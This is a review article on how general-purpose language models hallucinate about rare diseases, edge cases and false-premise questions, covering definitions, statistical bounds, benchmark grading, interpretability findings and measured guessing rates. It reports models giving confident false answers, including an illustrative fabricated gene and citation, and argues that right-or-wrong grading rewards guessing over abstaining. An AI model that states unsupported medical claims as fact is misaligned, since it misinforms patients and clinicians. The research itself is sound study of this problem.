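# Hallucination by general-purpose language models on rare medical conditions and edge cases: frequency, causes and detection

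## What counts as a medical hallucination, a rare condition and an edge case?

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. General-purpose ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on many subjects, including medicine. Some of their medical answers are fluent and specific but false, which researchers call hallucination. The risk is greatest when little has been written about a disease, when a patient's case differs from the textbook description, or when the question contains a mistake.

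In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot what causes alkaptonuria, a rare inherited disorder. The chatbot replies that the body lacks an enzyme for breaking down homogentisic acid, which builds up, darkens the urine and stains cartilage. It names FAH as the faulty gene and recommends "Lindqvist and Amaro, 2014" on joint disease in adults with the condition. The mechanism is right, but the faulty gene is actually HGD. Mutations in FAH cause tyrosinaemia type I, another disorder of the same chemical pathway. The recommended article does not exist. All three statements come in the same assured tone, so a reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell from the reply which are true.

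The even tone follows from how a model writes. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and everything written so far, and the software picks one. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product, which Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write as

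$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model produces a gene symbol by this procedure just as it produces the word "the", and no step looks up a fact. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone. In retrieval augmentation, software first searches an outside source and adds the passages it finds to *x*. The weights still produce the answer, but it can now be checked against those passages.

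### False to the source, false to the world

Hallucination is plausible output that is false or lacks support in the evidence it should rest on. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something without an external stimulus. It is still the usual term for language models, although *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports the philosophical objection that a model is indifferent to truth and so cannot misperceive it.

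That definition covers two different faults. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts its source. For example, if a hospital letter lists a penicillin allergy and the model's summary lists a sulfonamide allergy, anyone with the letter can see the error. The FAH error has no source to contradict, so a reader needs outside knowledge to catch it. Most writers would call it an extrinsic hallucination.

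*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" more narrowly, for output inconsistent with the model's training data, and treats truth about the world separately, as factuality. Under this definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 has not hallucinated if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, because the answer is only out of date. Conversely, if a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and a model asked what the document says answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but still a hallucination because it contradicts the source.

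They make the split because the remedies differ. Declining to answer keeps a model from inventing facts but doesn't add to its knowledge. In medicine, the narrow test of comparing an answer with the training data is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect that data. Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in. A patient who is told the wrong gene is misinformed whatever the training data contained, so an answer given without a source has to be judged by whether it is true.

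### Neighbouring errors

Suppose the same chatbot receives the case of a 42-year-old man with a stiff, painful back and urine that darkens when left to stand. It repeats the findings correctly and adds, also correctly, that porphyria can darken urine, but it concludes that he has porphyria when he has alkaptonuria. A broad enough definition of hallucination includes this false conclusion; Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content. But the answer contains no invented fact, and doctors make the same mistake, so it is better to call this a diagnostic error. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* makes the same distinction, with one category for fabricated content and another for faulty reasoning from accurate information. An answer can contain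 both, for instance if the model also cites abdominal pain that the case never mentioned as evidence of porphyria.

Omission is harder to classify. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, lists "clinically consequential omission" as a type of hallucination because leaving out a contraindication can do as much harm as inventing one. The harm can be as great, but that is a weak reason to use one word for both faults, because they differ in how easily they can be detected. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error and asked AI judges to score both. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score 79 to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50 to 63% of the time (chance is 50%) when the error was a missing fact.

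Outdated advice was once correct. For example, an answer that no drug is licensed for alkaptonuria was right in the EU until 2020, when nitisinone was approved for adults with the disease. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) counts mismatches between guideline versions separately from hallucinations. Of the 606 instances flagged in its audit, 284 were true hallucinations, 37 were mismatches between guideline versions, 50 were deviations between sources, and 235 were mistakes by the verifier. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have more than doubled the total.

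Whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination can also depend on whether the model expresses doubt. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, annotators marked unsupported claims presented as fact as hallucinations, but marked wrong answers given with hesitation as ordinary errors. Someone who reads "possibly FAH, but I am not certain" at least knows to check. The usefulness of that warning depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Rank calibration is a weaker standard that requires only that less certain answers be worse on average. A model can also go beyond hedging and abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that the answer is not known.

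### When a note contains what nobody said

Researchers disagree most about whether a reasonable inference counts as a hallucination. AI scribes, products that draft the clinical note from a recording, write down conclusions that nobody said aloud during the visit, as doctors do.

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim in a clinical note is not a hallucination merely because the conversation doesn't state it. They work for Augnito, a vendor with an interest in low error rates. They had a language model write a note for each of 100 anonymised transcripts, then had a judge model check every claim under two sets of instructions. The literal instructions told the judge to flag anything not explicitly stated in the conversation. The revised instructions told it to accept paraphrase, brand names and any inference a trained clinician would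 draw, and gave it entries from standard medical terminologies. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under the literal instructions and 9.1% under the revised ones. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

One of their cases is a patient with burning stomach pain who has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months.

| Claim assessed | Basis in the conversation | Literal judge | Revised judge |
|---|---|---|---|
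| Penicillin allergy, rash | The patient mentions both | Accepted | Accepted |
| Pain is "postprandial and nocturnal" | "After I eat", "at night" | Flagged | Accepted |
| Takes lisinopril | The patient gives the brand name, Zestril | Flagged | Accepted |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, ibuprofen, father's ulcers, a test for ulcer-causing bacteria; no spoken diagnosis | Flagged | Accepted |
| "Alert, in no acute distress" | Nobody describes this | Flagged | Accepted |
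| Family history of colorectal cancer | None | Flagged | Flagged |
| Allergy to sulfonamides | Contradicts the stated allergy | Flagged | Flagged |

The literal judge is clearly wrong about lisinopril, and flagging "postprandial" is not useful. The ulcer is also a fair inference. But Vachhani and colleagues defend "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, and the transcript they print contains no vital signs. Their sample note also lists a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, and the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. The similar averages for the judge and the human annotators do not show that they flagged the same claims.

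Other researchers apply the literal standard. *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* counted any clue that could not be verified in the interview notes as a hallucination, even a likely guess such as disturbed sleep in a patient with depression. By that rule, 30.2% of the clues drawn from Korean notes and 13.4% of those drawn from English translations were hallucinated. These rates combine likely guesses with clear errors, such as identifying the patient's mother as a grandmother.

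A third position is that neither standard gives the true rate. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave one model the same 1,295 suspected errors in scribes' notes twice, changing only the instruction. The model upheld 9.3% of them when told to reject a suspected error wherever that was defensible, and 79.0% when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

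Notes written by people can also contain hallucinations, which makes them an unreliable baseline. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 40 expert-written reference notes from a public benchmark and found hallucinations in 32. One note in the benchmark records a tender left wrist in a patient who had come about the right arm.

One workable definition counts any observation, measurement or piece of history that nobody supplied as a hallucination, however likely it may be, but excludes reasonable conclusions from stated facts. If a model writes "peptic ulcer disease", the next doctor can trace that conclusion back to the patient's ibuprofen use and pain, and disagree with it. But if the model adds "in no acute distress" without being told so, later readers will assume that somebody observed it. Not every study uses this definition, so a hallucination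 rate means little without the definition used to calculate it.

### Rare and ultra-rare disease

"Rare disease" has a legal meaning because governments offer incentives to develop drugs for small markets. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (2000) sets the threshold at no more than five people in 10,000 for life-threatening or chronically debilitating conditions. The United States threshold is fewer than 200,000 people nationwide, or about six in 10,000 at the present population. The EU has just reformed its pharmaceutical law, but most of the new provisions apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

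Counts of rare diseases vary by source. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) reports 6,172 in Orphanet, a reference database run from the French research institute Inserm. *Meeting abstracts from the 12th European Conference on Rare Diseases* (Yamazaki, Lucano and colleagues, 2024) gives 6,349, leaving out subtypes and broad categories. The FDA, the US drug regulator, puts the number above 10,000, probably in part because it divides diseases into more subtypes. Estimates of the share of people affected also differ. Yamazaki and colleagues cite 3.5 to 5.9% of the general population, while the FDA gives about one in ten Americans.

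Patients are spread very unevenly across these diseases. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that 4.2% of the diseases they analysed account for about four-fifths of patients, while 84.5% have a prevalence below one in a million. One in a million is a convenient cut-off for "ultra-rare", which has no single agreed definition. Many of these conditions have very little data on record. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* drew on 3,728 diseases with usable data, but for 2,947 of them Orphanet had only a number of reported cases or families, not a direct prevalence figure.

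Whether a disease is legally rare is a rough guide to how much text about it a model could have been trained on. *Decoding Rarity* (Carbonari, Veltri and Guzzi, 2024) notes that cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease both qualify as rare. Both have enormous literatures, unlike a disorder known from six families.

Orphanet gives each disease an identifier and records its prevalence and associated genes, so a lookup would reveal the FAH error. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary that similarly gives each sign or symptom a code (a seizure is HP:0001250) and groups specific terms under general ones. Researchers can record a patient's case as a list of these codes and compare it with the known features of a disease, whatever words the doctor used.

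### Three situations

Alkaptonuria is a real but rare condition. A question about it has a correct, published answer, but the model may not have learned it. If the model hasn't, abstaining is the best it can do.

An edge case is a medical question outside the usual pattern, such as an atypical presentation, an unusual combination of conditions or an exception to a rule. It can involve a familiar disease. A heart attack that causes nausea and breathlessness but no chest pain is an edge case, even though models are trained on a great deal of text about heart attacks. The danger is that a model may give the usual answer where it does not apply. Many of the resulting errors are misjudgements that contain no invented facts, so a count of fabrications would miss them.

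A false-premise question is based on something untrue or non-existent, such as an invented disease or laboratory test. The error may also be subtler, as in "How do FAH mutations cause alkaptonuria?", where the gene and the disease are real but the mutations do not cause the disease. No direct answer can be correct, so the model has to reject the premise. Bang and colleagues give a non-medical example in which a user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist and the model describes its stock of novels. Scores on such tests need careful interpretation because, as Agnimo and colleagues point out about the test for non-existent things in *HalluLens*, it records whether the model failed to abstain and does not directly identify the false statements that followed.

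## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

A model can produce the words "I don't know" as easily as any others, but it often gives a specific answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Detection methods such as semantic entropy exploit this kind of inconsistency. Models guess partly because of how they learn from text and partly because of how developers grade them afterwards.

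### Facts that follow no pattern

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights until it predicts a very large collection of text well. The result is a base model. In post-training, they use example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn the base model into an assistant. The best-known statistical explanation of hallucination concerns the base model.

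*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) separates systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, from arbitrary ones, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule behind a systematic fact and apply it to new cases, but it can only guess at an arbitrary fact that was missing from its training data. The paper shows that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods even under unrealistically good conditions, in which every statement in the training text is true, the world never changes and no question is misleading.

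The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%, because the number of species caught only once indicates how often new species are still turning up. Similarly, if 20% of the arbitrary facts stated in a text occur there exactly once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be new to a model trained on that text.

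A calibrated base model reserves about that much probability for statements it has never seen. (Calibration has a special sense here: the statements that the model produces with a given probability also make up about that share of natural text.) But nothing in the training text shows which unseen statements are true, and for each true one there are many false ones that look just as plausible. Nearly all of the reserved 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the bound, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

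$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen exactly once and *n* is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny when possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The bound also needs a regularity assumption, that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

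The unavoidable errors come from facts that the training text left out. The number of facts that appear only once in the text indicates how many are missing, but a model can still memorise a fact that appears once.

Kalai and Vempala's argument gives no statistical reason for a model to make up references like "Lindqvist and Amaro, 2014", because few real references occur only once. Even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model's weights have to store a great deal besides article titles.

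### Writing a true statement and recognising one

That first version had no questions in it and no option to abstain. Kalai and colleagues added both by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test, called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors drawn at random from a set *E* of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If *V* is the set of valid statements, then

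$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items it misclassifies. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The proof starts from the fact that half the test items are errors and half are valid statements, so twice err<sub>iiv</sub> equals the share of errors accepted plus the share of valid statements rejected. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the model's total probability for those errors. The share of valid statements rejected is at most δ plus the model's total probability for all rejected statements, both errors and valid ones. The rejected valid statements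 contribute at most |*V*|/|*E*| to that total, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The accepted and rejected errors together have probability err, so 2 err<sub>iiv</sub> ≤ err + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ, which rearranges to the result.

Suppose a model is asked which gene causes alkaptonuria. The valid replies are HGD and "I don't know", and the errors are the rest of the roughly 20,000 human genes, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.0001. If the model's probabilities separate true from false gene statements no better than a coin toss, err<sub>iiv</sub> is close to 0.5, and a calibrated model will give the wrong gene almost every time.

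Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, training has not reached its optimum, and more training will make that correction. OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which both papers reprint, give some direct evidence. They show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training.

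Models also make errors when they have the information needed to work out the answer. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Such reasoning helps with this kind of error, but it cannot supply a fact that the training text never mentioned, such as the name of a gene.

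### If a fifth of disease genes appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the general result into a floor based on the singleton rate sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the total number *N* of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

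where |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*.

Suppose that 20% of the training statements linking a disease to its gene concern a disease whose gene the text gives only once. Informally, a calibrated base model asked 1,000 questions about which gene is linked to a disease will get at least about 200 wrong, provided the diseases come up in the same proportions as in the text. This does not mean that the model is wrong about a fifth of all diseases, because diseases that people write about often count for more.

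The exact guarantee is weaker than the informal one because the term containing *N* shrinks slowly as *N* grows. With 30,000 statements, 6,000 of them singletons (about as many as the rare diseases in Orphanet), that term is 0.56, which puts the floor below zero, so it guarantees nothing. With 100 million statements and the same share of singletons, the term is 0.015 and the floor is 18.5%, less δ. A text might contain that many statements about arbitrary facts, but none contains that many about disease genes. For a small field such as rare-disease genetics, the singleton rate is better treated as an estimate of what is missing than as a proven minimum.

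The names of disease genes are also not wholly arbitrary. HGD is named after homogentisate dioxygenase, the enzyme that people with alkaptonuria lack, so a model that has learned the chemistry can work out the gene. Details such as the number of families ever reported, or the year of the first report, fit the theory better because they are harder to infer. But the theory also leaves out the mistakes in real training text, and people may ask about rare diseases more often than authors write about them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the theory predicts. How closely medical accuracy follows the amount of text on a disease has to be measured.

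*Innovation* (2026), one reply from other theorists, restates the 2023 bounds, adds new lower bounds, and shows that one of the 2023 bounds needs an extra assumption to remain informative for large training texts. The assumption concerns how probability is spread over unseen statements. Without it, the bound's error term grows with the size *n* of the training text, and the bound becomes uninformative once *n* exceeds roughly |*U*|/*K*, where *U* is the set of statements missing from the text and *K* limits how many statements are true. For example, with 10,000 diseases, one gene for each and 20,000 candidate genes, there are 200 million possible statements, of which 10,000 are true. The bound would then be uninformative beyond about 20,000 training statements.

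Hallucination is still not inevitable, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, did sums with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of text. A chatbot doesn't have to be a good model of text after post-training either, so the floor on errors doesn't apply to it, and something else must explain why chatbots still guess.

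### What the grading rewards

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, so a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know". For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores about 0.003 points on average.

Two hypothetical models both know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One abstains on the remaining 30. The other guesses, gets three right by luck and makes 27 false statements. The usual grading puts the guesser ahead, 73 to 70. If the grader took off a point for each error, the guesser would score 46 and the cautious model would still score 70.

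Post-training that rewards only correct answers reinforces guesses that happen to be right and never reinforces "I don't know", whether or not the model is aware of how it is scored. Developers add to this effect when they choose between versions of a model by benchmark score. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, makes the same point about the laboratories' incentives.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target *t* to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

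$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Expanding both sides gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model therefore gains by answering only when its confidence *p* exceeds the target *t*.

At *t* = 0.75 an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. The same model should answer under a more lenient rule:

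| Confidence target *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues want AI researchers who apply such penalties to state the confidence target openly, so that a single model can do well at every level of strictness by adjusting when it answers. They also want the penalties built into the main benchmarks. They argue that a separate hallucination test has little influence on a developer if improving on it lowers the developer's scores on ten other tests.

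*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives persuasive but limited evidence that grading rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its scoring guide might still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. This evidence shows that the scoring favours guessing, but not that it caused any particular model to guess. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, where they could presumably have run an experiment to test that.

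The proposal also depends on the model having a usable internal measure of confidence, which post-training can damage, as the GPT-4 charts show. A single target also treats all errors alike, even though in medicine a wrong dose may cause harm that a wrong year of discovery would not. Kalai and colleagues accept that a penalty matched to real harm would be ideal, but consider it impractical because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

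### Familiar names and missing details

A model can abstain at the right moments only if its computations differ between names it has learned about and names it has not. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a difference in two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on those lists, breaks each list down into a small number of components, called features, that people can often interpret. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of lists.

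The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. Some features inside the models responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four types. One feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", but not on "Michael Jordan" or "Yellow Submarine". The clearest features were in the middle layers of the network.

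To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal representation of the name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller, opposite effect. For example, the original model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but the altered model invented an answer. When the researchers removed the unknown-name direction from the weights, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

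When a model recalls a fact, certain components late in the network, called attention heads, copy information from the position of the name to the position where the answer will appear. The unknown-name feature works partly by making those heads draw less on the name. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have taught the chat model to decline by reusing an existing signal.

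In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models. A user's question activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, and a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball, but for Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it responds with an apology and a statement that it has no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

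A model can give a false answer when it recognises a name but does not know the details. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they held back the default refusal. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher. In effect, the model treated recognising a name as a sign that it could answer a question about that person's work.

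The same gap could easily occur with a rare disease, where a model recognizes the name but doesn't know the details. Alkaptonuria, for example, has a place in the history of genetics, so its name probably appears many times in any large collection of text, but the results of a particular trial or the evidence on treating children appear far less often. On this account, the familiar name would stop the model from refusing a question about such a detail, whereas it might answer "I don't know" when asked about a disorder known from six families. This is an extrapolation, since neither group of researchers tested diseases. Jung and Gonen (2026) also found in *PHANTOMBENCH* that models often describe concepts that do not exist, so an unfamiliar name does not guarantee that a model will abstain.

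The circuit findings have limits even for the models studied. The Anthropic researchers had to alter features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that the answer would be wrong. The best feature they found separated right from wrong answers moderately well, scoring 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

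A small follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends the work to other languages and shows that a model can be wrong about a name it treats as familiar. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the known-name features affects this wrong answer just as it affects correct ones.

### How often current models guess

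Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a benchmark that measures guessing separately from knowledge. They work at Artificial Analysis, which still uses the test to compare new models. It has 6,000 difficult questions in six domains, one of them health, and each has a short, exact answer. One example is how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the true pelvis in an adult man. The model has no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if confident. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in those four categories, then

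$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not among all questions or all the answers it gave. If a model got 65% of the questions right, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 21% of all questions wrongly.

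The Index subtracts one point for an error, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, a threshold so low that few doctors would accept it for a drug dose.

Results from 2025 show why accuracy and hallucination rate both matter. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22%. Haiku scores slightly higher on the Index, at about −6 against −10, even though it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly.

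By autumn 2026 the leading models knew far more, but they still differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The October figures for Claude and Gemini come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for the newest OpenAI models come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Chinese news site Huxiu also reports the two Gemini rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

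| Model | Developer | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |

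The apparent rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra may be due to changes in the questions, because the benchmark had reached version 1.1 by November. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon is much too large to explain that way. In November the two models scored one point apart on the company's index of general ability, yet one guessed more than four times as often as the other when it lacked the answer. General ability evidently doesn't determine how often a model guesses. This fits the view that training choices matter a great deal, though it doesn't show which ones.

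A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model that abstained from every question would score 0%. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. Conversely, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on AA-Omniscience in October even though its rate was nearly three times that of Gemini 4 Argon.

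These rates all pool the six domains, so they are not rates for medical questions. Jackson and colleagues found that the best model varied by domain, so a model's overall rate may not reliably predict how it behaves on health questions. The test also differs from ordinary use. Patients who ask a chatbot about a rare disease seldom tell it to answer only if confident, which could make guessing more common than in the test. But many chatbots can now search the web, which the test forbids.

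## Why are rare conditions more exposed than common ones?

A model learns about a disease from text, so the amount written about the disease matters directly and the number of patients only indirectly. Cystic fibrosis is rare but has a large literature. Geographic tongue, a harmless condition that causes smooth red patches on the tongue, affects perhaps 1–2% of people but has attracted a small fraction of that research.

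Collections of rare cases are just as uneven. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorted published patient records by how common each disease is. The group of less rare diseases, those affecting at least one person in 100,000, had 1,167 records but only 81 diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1, which medical textbooks routinely describe, accounted for 405 of the records. Small language models ranked the right diagnosis first in about 40% of cases in this group, mostly because of a few well-known diseases. When the researchers gave each disease equal weight, the figure fell to about 10%.

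### Counting the documents behind an answer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the finding that accuracy rises with the number of relevant training documents. The study used general-knowledge questions, such as where the poet Dante was born. It counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, here Dante and Florence. The researchers used name-recognition software to find these mentions in 2.1 terabytes of training text.

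Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training text. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Kalai and Vempala's theory was about facts missing from the training text, and used the facts stated only once to estimate how much was missing. These results show that a model can also get facts wrong when its training text states them ten or a hundred times.

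The number of documents mentioning only the subject or only the answer predicted accuracy less well. It had no relation to accuracy when the two appeared together in fewer than five documents. If this holds in medicine, a model will not be more accurate about a detail rarely mentioned with a disease just because the disease is well known. The counts are rough, however. When the researchers hand-checked 300 of the documents counted as relevant, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something useful.

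Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure things are simply harder by measuring how well people answered questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

To test for causation, the researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then deleted every document relevant to 100 trivia questions from each frequency band and trained a second model on what was left, about 70% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It did about the same on questions that had had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably explains some of the drop in accuracy, but shorter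 training alone would not obviously lower accuracy most on the best-documented questions.

### Clinical facts, popular and obscure

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) applied this counting method to medicine in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* They took facts from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary that stores knowledge as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "type 1 diabetes, therapeutic procedure, insulin therapy". A template turns the subject and relation into a question, and the object is the expected answer. For each triple, software counted how many of 37 million abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, mention both the subject and the object. They classed a fact as long-tail if fewer than 10 abstracts mentioned both.

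The resulting benchmark, CliKT, has 28,375 test questions. About 81% of them concern long-tail facts, and only 210 concern popular facts, those with a count of 1,000 or more. BioMedLM, a model trained on PubMed, was 22.9% less accurate on long-tail facts than on popular ones, and Meta's Llama 2 was 16.9% less accurate. These differences are relative, so a model that got 50% of popular facts right would get about 39% of long-tail facts right if its accuracy fell as much as BioMedLM's.

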